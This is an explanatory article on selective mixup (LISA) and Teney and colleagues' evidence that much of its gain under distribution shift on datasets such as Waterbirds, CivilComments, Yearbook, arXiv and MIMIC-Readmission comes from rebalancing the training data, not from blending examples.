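# Damien Teney on selective mixup: how much of its gain under distribution shift comes from resampling

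## Selective mixup and the claim that mixing teaches invariance

Selective mixup trains a classifier on blends of two examples, using a rule to decide which examples can be paired. Around 2022 it scored well on benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data. Do its gains come from the blending or from the choice of pairs?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced LISA, the best-known version of selective mixup, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They credited its gains to the blending, which they held leads a model to ignore irrelevant features of its input. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) replied in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that choosing the pairs also rebalances the training data, and that this accounts for part of the gain on some datasets and all of it on others. Damien Teney,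 the lead author, is a researcher at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland.

### Distribution shift and the worst group

Machine learning usually assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on patients from other hospitals. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they follow the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not.

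Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Each example counts equally in this average, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data carries about 1% of the weight.

Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, illustrates the trouble this can cause. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The class is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, which a model has to predict. The domain is a recorded attribute of an example other than its class, here the background, land or water. Each combination of class and domain is a group. The test counts below come from *SAGE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem.

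| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 642 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 642 |

The background alone gives the right answer on 95% of the training images. On the test images it gives the right answer half the time, because each type of bird appears there equally often on land and on water. A link between the class and an irrelevant feature that holds in training and fails at test time is a spurious correlation. (Teney and colleagues describe this one as reversed at test time. The counts show it absent, which is a milder shift.)

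High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy in distribution but only 60.0% on its worst group. The second figure, called worst-group accuracy, is the usual score on such datasets. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

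In the general formulation of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose *Change is Hard* benchmarks 20 training methods, the training distribution is a mixture of groups, Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and α_g is the group's share. The test distribution, Σ β_g P_g, contains the same groups in different, unknown shares. The average loss over groups can never exceed the loss on the worst group, so guarding against every possible β means minimizing the loss on the worst group. The worst-group score therefore treats a group of 56 training images the same as a group of 3,498.

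If the groups are known, there are simple remedies. Upweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss. Resampling draws training examples so that classes, domains or groups appear in chosen proportions. Equalizing the groups in Waterbirds, for example, means drawing each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss.

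### Mixup and its random pairs

Mixup is older than these worries about groups. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, replaced training examples with weighted averages of two. Let x and x′ be two inputs, such as images stored as arrays of pixel values, and let y and y′ be their labels, each a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The new example is

input: c·x + (1−c)·x′

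label: c·y + (1−c)·y′

where c is a random number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.7, a landbird and a waterbird give a double exposure in which the landbird is the stronger image, with the label "0.7 landbird, 0.3 waterbird".

Mixup was meant to make a model's outputs change in a straight line from one training example to the next. It worked well on ordinary test data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs at random, which is now called vanilla mixup. They also tried blending only inputs with the same label, but this did not produce the gains. So if same-label blending helps under distribution shift, the original rationale for mixup will not explain it.

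Mixing random pairs does little to weaken a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, bird and background match in both images of about 90% of random pairs. Blending a landbird on land with a waterbird on water at c = 0.7 gives a label that is 70% landbird and a background that is 70% land, so the background still predicts the label exactly.

### LISA's two rules

Selective mixup uses the same formula but mixes only pairs that meet a selection criterion. LISA, short for "Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation", has two such criteria.

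The same-class rule pairs examples of the same class from different domains, such as a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The blended label is "waterbird" for any value of c, but the background can range from nearly all water to nearly all land. Over many such blends, the background therefore doesn't help predict the label.

The same-domain rule pairs examples of different classes from the same domain, such as a waterbird on land and a landbird on land. As c changes, the label shifts from one class to the other while the background remains land, so only the birds can account for the change. A model that relied on the background would predict the same label for images whose labels differ.

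The goal in both arguments is an invariant predictor, one whose output depends on the class and not on the domain. Earlier methods sought invariance by adding a penalty to the loss, but Yao and colleagues point out that such penalties perform unevenly across datasets and can restrict what a model can learn. LISA needs no penalty because the mixed examples are supposed to make the domain useless for predicting the class.

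Each training step in the published algorithm draws c from the Beta(2,2) distribution, which favours values near one half, and then draws a batch of training examples. It uses the same-class rule with probability p_sel and the same-domain rule otherwise. It blends each example with a random partner that meets the rule, then updates the model on the blends. Yao and colleagues tuned p_sel for each dataset, choosing 0.5 for Waterbirds and 1.0, the same-class rule alone, for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The domains in CivilComments are eight demographic identities, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the same-class rule helps more when there are many domains. Two comments can't be sensibly averaged, so for text they blended the network's internal representations instead.

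The algorithm draws its first batch from the training data without balancing the groups, but the training details for these datasets describe drawing "a batch of data per group". If those batches are equal in size, the groups are already balanced before any mixing.

### The scores of 2022

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with ERM, upweighting, GroupDRO and several methods that penalize dependence on the domain. To test whether any kind of blending would be enough, they also ran vanilla mixup and in-group mixup, which blends only examples of the same class and domain, each with and without upweighting. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

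| Training method | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 70.0% |
| Vanilla mixup | 56.2% | 67.2% |
| Vanilla mixup + upweighting | 85.6% | 66.1% |
| In-group mixup | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| In-group mixup + upweighting | 87.1% | 69.3% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 72.6% |

The case for invariance rests on LISA's lead over the other kinds of mixup. Vanilla mixup made results worse on Waterbirds, and in-group mixup helped only a little, so blending in general is not the cause. Adding upweighting to another kind of blending is not enough either, since LISA beat both combinations on both datasets, and on two more, one of coloured digits and one of celebrity faces. Yao and colleagues concluded that the gains come from cancelling the spurious correlation by mixing pairs that cross domains or classes.

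The result for plain upweighting gives some reason to doubt this otherwise reasonable inference. On Waterbirds, LISA gained 25.5 points over ERM, and upweighting, which does no mixing, gained 24.3. The 1.2-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.3 for upweighting and 0.6 for LISA). Adding either kind of mixup to upweighting lowered the score, so upweighting alone was a stronger baseline for LISA on this dataset than the combined methods.

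LISA compares better with upweighting on CivilComments, where it leads by 3.4 points. Part of that margin may reflect how well the upweighting baseline was tuned, since *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 72.0% on the same dataset for a baseline that reweights the groups. Scores from different codebases are hard to compare, though, and Teney and colleagues noticed considerable variation in published results for supposedly identical methods. The best evidence that blending adds something comes from the celebrity faces dataset, where upweighting reached 83.3%, vanilla mixup with upweighting 88.0%, and LISA 89.3%. But most of that improvement came with vanilla mixup's random pairs, which the invariance explanation does not cover.

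LISA also had the best score on five datasets whose test domains do not occur in training. On Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumours in tissue scans from a new hospital, it averaged 77.1% against 70.3% for ERM, with standard deviations above six points for both. But for three of the five datasets, Yao and colleagues got their best results by pairing examples of the same class without regard to domain. These pairs crossed domains only by chance, so the results are weaker support for the idea that the gain comes from mixing across domains.

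In a more telling experiment, reported in an appendix, Yao and colleagues equalized the groups in the training data, which removes the spurious correlation, and trained again. On the balanced Waterbirds, ERM scored 88.07%, vanilla mixup 88.23% and LISA 87.05%. They took this as confirmation that LISA's advantage, which disappeared along with the spurious correlation, is not a general benefit of more varied data. That inference is reasonable, but balancing the groups also brought ERM to within about a point of what LISA had achieved on the original data.

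### Measuring invariance

Better scores are indirect evidence of invariance, and Yao and colleagues also tried to measure it directly. Their two main measures use a model's logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. First, they trained a linear classifier to predict the domain from the logits. Its accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.99% for ERM, 94.49% for vanilla mixup and 90.28% for LISA. Second, they estimated the distribution of each class's logits in each domain and computed the divergence between domains, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.888 for ERM, 2.912 for vanilla mixup and 0.134 for LISA.

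The divergence is the more persuasive of the two measures. Predicting the domain from the logits is a flawed test when class and domain are correlated. In data with the same mix as the training set, logits that encoded only the type of bird would still be enough to predict the background 95% of the time. The divergence avoids this problem by comparing images of a single class. Its large fall, from 1.888 to 0.134, supports the claim that LISA's predictions depend much less on the background.

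It does not show why they do. The comparison includes LISA, ERM, vanilla mixup and three of the methods with penalties, but leaves out upweighting, GroupDRO and ERM on balanced data. In balanced data the background no longer predicts the bird, so a model trained on such data might well show the same drop.

### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about a simplified setting. Each of the four groups is a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. The vector Δ from the centre of one class to the centre of the other is the same in both domains, so it helps predict the class in either one. Classes and domains are each split evenly, but each of the two minority groups makes up a share α of less than a quarter of the data. Class and domain are therefore correlated, and the difference between the class averages over the whole training set combines Δ with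 the shift from one domain to the other. A linear model trained with ERM relies on this combination.

The theorem assumes that the spurious correlation is strong, meaning that the mixture and Δ point in sufficiently different directions, and that the clouds are not too far apart. LISA then has a lower worst-group error than ERM and vanilla mixup for any value of p_sel, up to a sampling error that vanishes only when the minority groups are large compared with the number of input dimensions. Waterbirds is far from meeting that condition, since its smallest group has 56 images with thousands of pixels each.

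The proof shows that vanilla mixup, which blends random pairs, multiplies the variance of the inputs and their covariance with the labels by the same factor. With unlimited data, it therefore fits the same model as ERM and has the same worst-group error. Any improvement over ERM in this setting comes from how the pairs are selected. Under either of LISA's selection rules, the covariance between inputs and labels becomes proportional to Δ, as desired.

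The same thing happens, however, with equal numbers of examples from the four groups and no blending. A short calculation in the same model shows that least squares on balanced data finds a slope proportional to (Σ + aΔ₀Δ₀ᵀ)⁻¹Δ, with a = 1/4, where Σ is the common covariance of the clouds and Δ₀ is the step between domains. LISA's slopes have the same form. With c drawn from Beta(2,2), a is 1/12 under the same-class rule and 5/12 under the same-domain rule. A larger a means less reliance on the domain, so balancing without blending falls between LISA's two rules. The theorem compares LISA only with ERM on the unbalanced data and with vanilla mixup, so it cannot show that LISA's blending is better than balancing the groups without blending.

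### The missing experiment

Yao and colleagues tested rebalancing as a rival to LISA, using upweighting alone and in combination with vanilla mixup and in-group mixup. But they never trained on the pairs that LISA selects without blending them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a landbird on water improved the model because LISA blended it with another image, or because the pairing rule drew it far more often than ERM would have. Teney and colleagues, who ran this test under the name selective sampling, observe that earlier studies of selective mixup had all omitted it.

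## How choosing the pairs rebalances the training data

Training on selected pairs without blending them can beat ERM only if the selection changes how often each kind of example is sampled. Teney and colleagues show that most selection criteria change these frequencies, and the effect follows from simple arithmetic.

### Starting images and partners

In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, so 77% of the images a model sees under ERM do too. Selective mixup draws the first image of each pair from the same unaltered data, so 77% of these starting images also show landbirds. It then picks a partner at random from the images that meet the selection criterion. Depending on the criterion, the mix of partners can be very different from the mix of starting images.

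Let p be the list of class shares in the dataset and p̃ the class shares among the partners. The model sees one partner for every starting image, so the classes it trains on have the shares

(p + p̃) / 2

Blending leaves this average unchanged. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is linear in the label, so the loss for a blend labeled "0.7 landbird, 0.3 waterbird" is 0.7 times the loss for "landbird" plus 0.3 times the loss for "waterbird". LISA draws the mixing coefficient c from a distribution symmetric around one half, so starting images and their partners count equally over many blends.

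With two classes and the criterion "different class", p̃ is p with its two entries swapped. If 77% of starting images show landbirds, 77% of their partners show waterbirds. The average of the two distributions is exactly 50/50, because every pair contains one image of each class. Balancing the classes is a classical remedy for imbalanced data, and here it is a side effect of the rule for pairing images.

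### The Waterbirds arithmetic

Groups can be unequal even when classes are equal. The following shares for each criterion are based on the Waterbirds training counts and include both starting images and partners.

| Selection criterion | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.0% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Different class | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
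| Different domain, same class | 38.4% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| Same domain, different class | 37.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

Under the "different class" criterion, the partner of a landbird is a random waterbird. About 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, so about 95% of these partners are too. The partners of waterbirds are likewise mostly landbirds on land. The two classes become equally common, but the background still matches the class in about 95% of the images, so the spurious correlation is as strong as before.

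"Different domain, same class" is LISA's same-class rule. A landbird on land is always paired with a landbird on water, and vice versa, so the two landbird groups end up with equal shares, as do the two waterbird groups. The background then carries no information about the bird's class. The classes stay at 77/23 because a partner always has the same class as its starting image.

LISA's same-domain rule, "same domain, different class", fixes both problems. It pairs landbirds with waterbirds on the same background, so each class makes up half the birds on that background. Only the backgrounds remain unequal, at 74% land and 26% water. On land, the model sees each waterbird as often, relative to each landbird, as it would if all four groups had equal shares.

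Teney and colleagues counted the images that each method sampled in practice. The shares were 48/46/3/3 percent for "different class", 39/37/12/12 for "different domain, same class" and 38/36/13/13 for "same domain, different class", all within two percentage points of the calculated shares. Ordinary resampling to equal classes gave 48/47/3/2, almost the same as "different class".

LISA alternates between its two rules. With the even split that Yao and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, the training data averages 38% landbirds on land, 26% landbirds on water, 24% waterbirds on land and 12% waterbirds on water. That slightly reverses the original correlation, since waterbirds appear more often on land than on water. If the code starts from batches with equal groups, as the training details may imply, both rules keep every group at 25%. Either way, LISA trained on far more balanced data than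 ERM did.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, "different class" no longer makes the shares exactly equal, but it does move them closer together. Teney and colleagues state this as Theorem 3.1, in terms of entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when every example belongs to one class and reaches its maximum, ln C, when C classes are equally common. According to the theorem, the entropy of (p + p̃)/2 is never below the entropy of p.

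Take three classes with shares p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The formula in the published proof, p̃_i = (1 − p_i)/(C − 1), gives partner shares of (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). Averaging the two lists gives (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). Entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.07 nats, where the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

The proof that p̃ has higher entropy than p relies on showing that each share in p̃ is at least as close to 1/C as the matching share in p. That property doesn't guarantee higher entropy for every pair of distributions. The shares (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) are exactly as far from one quarter as (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), but they have lower entropy, 1.31 against 1.33. A different argument shows that the entropy of p̃ is at least as high as that of p. Under the formula, p̃ is an average of reordered copies of p. In the example, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) is the average of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Reordering does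 not change entropy, and averaging distributions with equal entropy cannot lower it.

A more practical problem is that the formula assumes the partner's class is drawn evenly from the other C − 1 classes, which does not match the method. The theorem's own definition and LISA's published algorithm both draw partners at random from all examples outside the starting image's class, so common classes supply more of the partners. In the example, a starting image from the second class gets a partner from the first class eight times out of nine. The combined shares are then about (0.49, 0.26, 0.26), and entropy rises to 1.05 nats instead of the 1.07 given by the formula.

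The theorem survives this correction. When partners come in proportion to their frequency, the share of class i among them is

p̃_i = p_i · (S − p_i/(1 − p_i)), where S = Σ p_j/(1 − p_j)

The multiplier in brackets is smaller for more common classes, so common classes lose share to rare ones. A little algebra shows that a more common class never ends up with a smaller share of the combined data than a rarer one, so this transfer cannot reduce entropy.

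However, the size of the effect can depend heavily on how partners are drawn. Suppose ten classes have 5% of the data each and a hundred classes have 0.5% each. The published formula reduces each common class from 5% to 2.9%. Drawing partners in proportion to their frequency reduces it only to 4.9%, because almost any random partner belongs to a different class. One of Teney and colleagues' datasets has 172 classes, and if their code follows the stated definition, the "different class" rule alone may barely rebalance that dataset.

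### Criteria that change less, or change something else

"Same class" alone has no resampling effect. The partner always has the starting image's class, so p̃ equals p. The group proportions also stay the same, because a random partner from a class is as likely to have a given background as any other image of that class. "Same domain" alone has no resampling effect for the same reason. Any gain under either criterion must therefore come from the blending, so these criteria help separate the effect of blending from that of resampling. Adding "different domain" or "different class" to the rule brings back the resampling effect.

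Theorem 3.1 also holds for domain shares, so the "different domain" criterion makes the domains more evenly represented. Whether it also balances the classes depends on the dataset. Teney and colleagues say it does, because it averages over domains with different class mixes, and in Waterbirds it lowers the landbird share from 77% to 57%. But it can also make the classes less balanced. Suppose 90% of the data come from a domain with its two classes split 50/50, and 10% from a domain that contains only the first class. The first class starts at 55% of the data. Under "different domain", the small domain supplies half of all examples, and the first class rises to 75%.

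A less formal version of the argument applies to the inputs. A criterion that favours rare domains also favours the inputs typical of them. In Waterbirds, "different domain" raises the share of images with a water background from 26% to 50%, which changes the mix of colours and textures in the training data. Teney and colleagues offer no theorem for inputs, because they see no obvious definition of a uniform distribution over images. They use the idea to explain why the best criterion varies between datasets. Some criteria change the class shares and so counter label shift, a change in how common the classes are, while others change the inputs and so counter covariate shift, a change in what the inputs look like.

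### When rebalancing should help

A classifier learns the share of each class in its training data, and this affects its predictions. Suppose an image is equally typical of two classes. A model trained on data with an 80/20 split should give the common class a probability of 80%, which is right if the test data have the same split. If the test data are balanced, the right probability is 50%, and the model will make too many errors on the rare class.

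Rebalancing should therefore help when the test data are more balanced than the training data, which Teney and colleagues call "regression toward the mean". (In statistics, the phrase usually means that extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones.) It should hurt when the test data are less balanced, or when a real imbalance persists. For example, if a disease affects 5% of patients both in training and in use, a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients will raise too many false alarms. Data from a new hospital or a later year won't necessarily be more balanced, so Teney and colleagues call this property accidental. They checked for it in their datasets, and they tested whether rebalancing hurts by swapping the training and test periods of one dataset.

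Balancing the classes may not help if the test data is only slightly more balanced than the training data. If the common class makes up 80% of the training data and 70% of the test data, a 50/50 training set is 20 percentage points away from the test data, while the original was only 10 away. By this measure, exact balancing brings the training data closer to the test data only if the common class makes up less than 65% of the test data, the midpoint between 80% and 50%.

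On Waterbirds, choosing pairs by "different domain, same class" gives the training data almost exactly the same group shares as the test images, so it would suit average accuracy on the test set. Equal groups are better suited to worst-group accuracy. Teney and colleagues count the advantage of equal groups as regression toward the mean too, although it comes from the metric and not from the test images.

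Rebalancing should also help when a spurious correlation reverses, even if the test data are as unbalanced as the training data, because balanced data lie between the two. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built such a case from clinical notes and online comments in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. In their training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and they reversed the ratio at test time. They kept the two labels and the two sources equally common overall, so either of LISA's rules, applied as published, would make each of the four combinations of label and source 25% of the data.

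Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy after the reversal was 57% for ERM, 58% for vanilla mixup and 62% for LISA. Resampling without mixing reached 64% when it repeated examples from small groups and 65% when it discarded examples from large ones. Tan and colleagues attribute LISA's advantage over most other methods to its balanced sampling. The gap between LISA and resampling is within the variation between runs on each dataset, but these results give no evidence that mixing adds to the benefit of balanced sampling.

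### Importance weighting

Statisticians have a general remedy for a known change in the data, importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by a ratio of test to training frequency. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace its use in ERM to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira from 2000. For label shift the weight on an example of class y is

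w(y) = p_test(y) / p_train(y)

Strictly defined, label shift changes how common the classes are but not what each class looks like. The average loss L_y on class y is then the same in training and test data, and the weighted training loss is

Σ p_train(y) · w(y) · L_y = Σ p_test(y) · L_y

which is the loss on the test data. With an 80/20 split in training and a 50/50 split at test time, the weights are 0.625 for the common class and 2.5 for the rare one. Resampling in proportion to these weights has the same effect on average. For two classes, "different class" amounts to importance weighting for a test set with equal classes.

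Importance weighting normally starts from knowledge or an estimate of the test distribution. One method that Kimura and Hino describe, black box shift estimation, runs an existing classifier on unlabelled test data and estimates the class shares from its predictions and its known pattern of errors. Selective mixup uses no such estimate. The criterion and the training data determine the shares in advance, so the resampling corrects the shift well only if the test data happen to have similar shares. Tuning the criterion on validation data can improve the match if the validation data resemble the test data.

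Sagawa and colleagues treated group balancing as importance weighting too, with weights inversely proportional to group size. Weighting groups equally is only a rough substitute for optimizing worst-group accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with upweighting, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with GroupDRO.

Weighting can also lose its effect in neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10, and found a large effect early in training that later faded. A network that already fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight. Teney and colleagues report each model at the epoch with its best validation score, so their results may show a larger benefit from resampling than if they had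 trained the models to the end.

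## Tests that separate mixing from resampling

If selective mixup works by rebalancing the training data, the pairs it selects should help just as much without blending. Teney and colleagues tested this with selective sampling, which selects pairs exactly as selective mixup does but puts the two members of each pair into the batch as separate examples. It then drops half of the examples at random to restore the usual batch size. Comparing selective sampling with ERM shows the effect of resampling, and comparing it with selective mixup under the same criterion shows the effect of blending.

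They ran both methods with a full range of criteria based on class and domain, along with ERM, vanilla mixup, and plain resampling to equalize the sizes of classes, domains or groups. They tested each criterion separately, whereas LISA alternates between two on some datasets. Each score is the average of nine runs with different random seeds. Most scores appear only in bar charts, so the rankings are easier to read than the sizes of the gaps.

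Teney and colleagues chose five datasets on which they say selective mixup had already helped. Three of them come from *Wild-Time*, which Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled to study data that change over time.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy |
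| Yearbook | Male or female, from a school portrait | Time period | Accuracy in the worst period |
| arXiv | A preprint's category, from its title | Time period | Accuracy in the worst period |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | Time period | AUROC in the worst period |

### Waterbirds and CivilComments

On Waterbirds, the criterion "same domain, different class" did best with and without blending. It is also the only criterion that equalizes the classes and removes the correlation between bird type and background. With blending, it matched plain resampling to equal groups. Teney and colleagues conclude that selective mixup's gain on this dataset comes entirely from resampling.

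This shows only that blending adds nothing once the data are rebalanced. Blending might still help a model trained on the original proportions, but that is less likely given that vanilla mixup, which blends without changing the proportions, scored below ERM.

On CivilComments, blending hurt performance. The best criterion with blending was again "same domain, different class", and it performed even better without blending. Teney and colleagues also tried many combinations of group resampling and selective mixup, and none beat group resampling alone.

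Yao and colleagues got their top score on CivilComments with LISA's same-class rule, but in Teney and colleagues' tests the rule ranked at the bottom of the criteria that used mixing. This may be because LISA's batches were already balanced by group, as its training details suggest. But when Teney and colleagues applied the rule to balanced groups, it still did no better than balancing alone.

### Yearbook

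The yearbook dataset contains portraits from American high schools, with about 15,000 from 1930 to 1970 for training and about 21,000 from later years for testing. The classes are slightly unbalanced in training, and resampling to equal classes clearly improved accuracy. Among the selection criteria applied without mixing, only those that include "different class" beat ERM, as the resampling explanation predicts.

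With blending, "different class" was no longer useful, and "same class" did significantly better than ERM. "Same class" alone does no resampling, so this gain must come from the blending. Combining same-class blending with resampling to equal classes gave the best score of any method on this dataset, which suggests the two gains are largely separate.

On yearbook, pairs from the same class and the same period ranked among the best, and requiring partners from different periods did not improve on "same class" alone. The benefit of blending these portraits therefore does not seem to depend on mixing domains, unlike the benefit that Yao and colleagues described for LISA.

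Teney and colleagues also measured how close each criterion brought the training data to the test data. They compared the class distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the images using the average distance from each test portrait to the nearest training portrait. In seven of the nine test periods, criteria that brought the data closer gave higher accuracy. They take this as evidence that resampling contributes even to the best blended variants.

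In the two earliest test periods, the correlation was reversed, and accuracy rose with divergence. Teney and colleagues say they expected this because the classes in those periods are even less balanced than in the training data. But if resampling helped by matching the class shares of the test data, a criterion that made the match worse should have lowered accuracy. Balancing seems to have helped in those periods for some other reason.

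This exception matters for the main result because the second of these periods is the hardest of the nine, and the main score is accuracy in the worst period. Accuracy there is around 66%, compared with about 93% in the easiest period.

### arXiv

The arXiv dataset has 172 classes, and their proportions at test time are closer to those in training than to equal shares. Resampling the classes to equal shares therefore overcorrects, and it scored too low to fit on the chart. Resampling the time periods to equal shares changes the class proportions less and scored much higher.

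Vanilla mixup clearly beat ERM on this dataset. The selective criteria beat ERM with and without blending, and they ranked similarly either way. Teney and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the KL divergence between its training class distribution and the test class distribution. The unblended variants fell close to a straight line, and blending raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. The effects of resampling and blending therefore seem to be additive, although the best new combination of the two was only marginally better than the best selective mixup.

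They then trained a model on data resampled to match the test set's class proportions, which in practice nobody would know in advance. Its accuracy was close to what the line predicted. This is the most direct evidence that matching the class proportions matters, because the experiment deliberately changes nothing else. The same pattern held when they repeated the analysis for each test period.

Teney and colleagues report that all the variants improved on ERM without blending, but "same class" and "same domain" should not have, since neither changes the proportions. The improvement for these two criteria may be noise, or it may come from the batches, which hold related examples together more often than ERM's do. If it comes from the batches, selective sampling does not isolate resampling quite as cleanly as they say.

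On arXiv, the variants with blending were more accurate out of distribution but much less accurate in distribution than those without it.

### Hospital readmissions

MIMIC-Readmission is an odd choice for a list of datasets on which selective mixup had helped, because LISA averaged 56.9% accuracy on it in the Wild-Time tests by Yao and colleagues, against 61.3% for ERM. Both scores are below the 66.5% that a model would get by always predicting the larger class in the test data.

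Teney and colleagues noticed that the network did worse than constant guessing. They replaced it with a simpler model and switched the metric to AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

By this measure, vanilla mixup and resampling to equal classes each improved on ERM. Unblended "different class" pairs did as well as equal classes, which is what the arithmetic for two classes implies, and blending them helped a little more. The best methods drew the first member of each pair evenly from the two classes and its partner at random from the whole dataset. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data, so its share of the combined examples is

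(50% + 78.2%) / 2 = 64.1%

Teney and colleagues measured 64.3%, close to the 66.5% in the test data. They argue that these methods did best because they corrected the label shift.

The other results make this explanation doubtful. Resampling to equal classes beat ERM, even though equal classes are 16.5 percentage points away from the test proportions and the original training data is only 11.7 points away. AUROC also does not depend on how common each class is at test time, because it always compares one patient from each class. Rebalancing must have helped the model rank patients, not just correct its estimate of how many will return.

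The role of blending is also unclear. Teney and colleagues say that vanilla mixup and resampling have independent effects on this dataset. But blending the pairs made almost no difference with the best sampling scheme, where an independent benefit should also have appeared.

### Regression toward the mean and the reversed yearbook

Teney and colleagues report regression toward the mean, the shift to more balanced data that their explanation relies on, in all five datasets. In the three Wild-Time datasets, the class proportions become more even over time. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shift comes only from the worst-group metric, and any dataset with unequal groups would show the same shift under that metric.

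Teney and colleagues also chose all five datasets because selective mixup was expected to work on them. Finding the property in each dataset is consistent with the explanation, but a real test needs a case where the property is absent. They acknowledged in their 2023 preprint that this choice kept them from fully verifying the predicted failure.

Teney and his coauthors reversed the yearbook data, training on the later portraits and testing on those from 1930 to 1970, which made the classes less balanced at test time than in training. As predicted, the methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset reduced it on the reversed one.

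Swapping the eras changes more than the class balance, though. The model now has to generalize from modern portraits to old ones, which differ in hairstyles, eyewear and how often people smile for the camera. The reversed task also seems easier, with average accuracies of roughly 84% to 92% across methods, compared with 81% to 84% in the original task.

The results suggest that class balance is not the only cause. Same-class blending, one of the methods that had helped on the original data, does not change the class proportions. If it also became harmful, as the description of the results implies, that harm must have another cause. A cleaner test would keep the eras in their original order and remove portraits of the rarer class from the test set until it was less balanced than the training set.

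### Is there enough evidence for resampling?

Reviewers objected that the evidence was too weak to support the claim that resampling helps. Teney and colleagues reply in an appendix to the published paper, citing the arithmetic of pair selection, the matching scores on Waterbirds, the correlations with divergence, the check for regression toward the mean, and the test on the reversed yearbook data.

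The reply is convincing on the narrow point. Selective sampling and plain resampling both change which examples the model sees without blending any, and both beat ERM on several datasets. Later results from Tan and colleagues also support it. Besides the three datasets on which simple resampling had the highest average, they tested three more text datasets, with sex, race or genre as the domain. On those three, LISA did about as well as discarding examples from the larger groups. But they did not run selective sampling, so their results cannot separate the effect of LISA's pair selection from that of its mixing.

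The evidence that resampling helps because the test data are more balanced is weaker. The arXiv model with the test set's class proportions supports this explanation well, but the early yearbook periods and the equal-class results on MIMIC-Readmission do not fit it. The result on the reversed yearbook has more than one possible cause.

Teney and colleagues ran everything on a single laptop, which led to several compromises:

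- The main Waterbirds and CivilComments results come from linear classifiers on frozen features. The network that turns an image or text into numbers stays fixed, and only the final layer learns.
- For CivilComments this network was BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers.
- For arXiv they used a random tenth of the data, after a few checks that this gave results similar to the full dataset.
- They first tuned the training settings for ERM and then used them for every method, which may put the others at a disadvantage.

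Freezing the features could bias the tests towards the resampling explanation, because a frozen network has little chance to learn invariance from blended examples. Teney and colleagues also trained the full networks for selected methods and found similar results, although with only one seed on CivilComments. The replacement model for MIMIC-Readmission adds up learned values for a patient's diagnosis and treatment codes, so those results may not carry over to larger networks.

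### Gains that resampling cannot explain

Some of LISA's published gains came from pairing examples of the same class without regard to domain, which does not rebalance anything. Yao and colleagues used this pairing on three datasets. The gain on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs. LISA gained about three points on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images with 62 types of land use, and two points on RxRx1, where a model must tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received.

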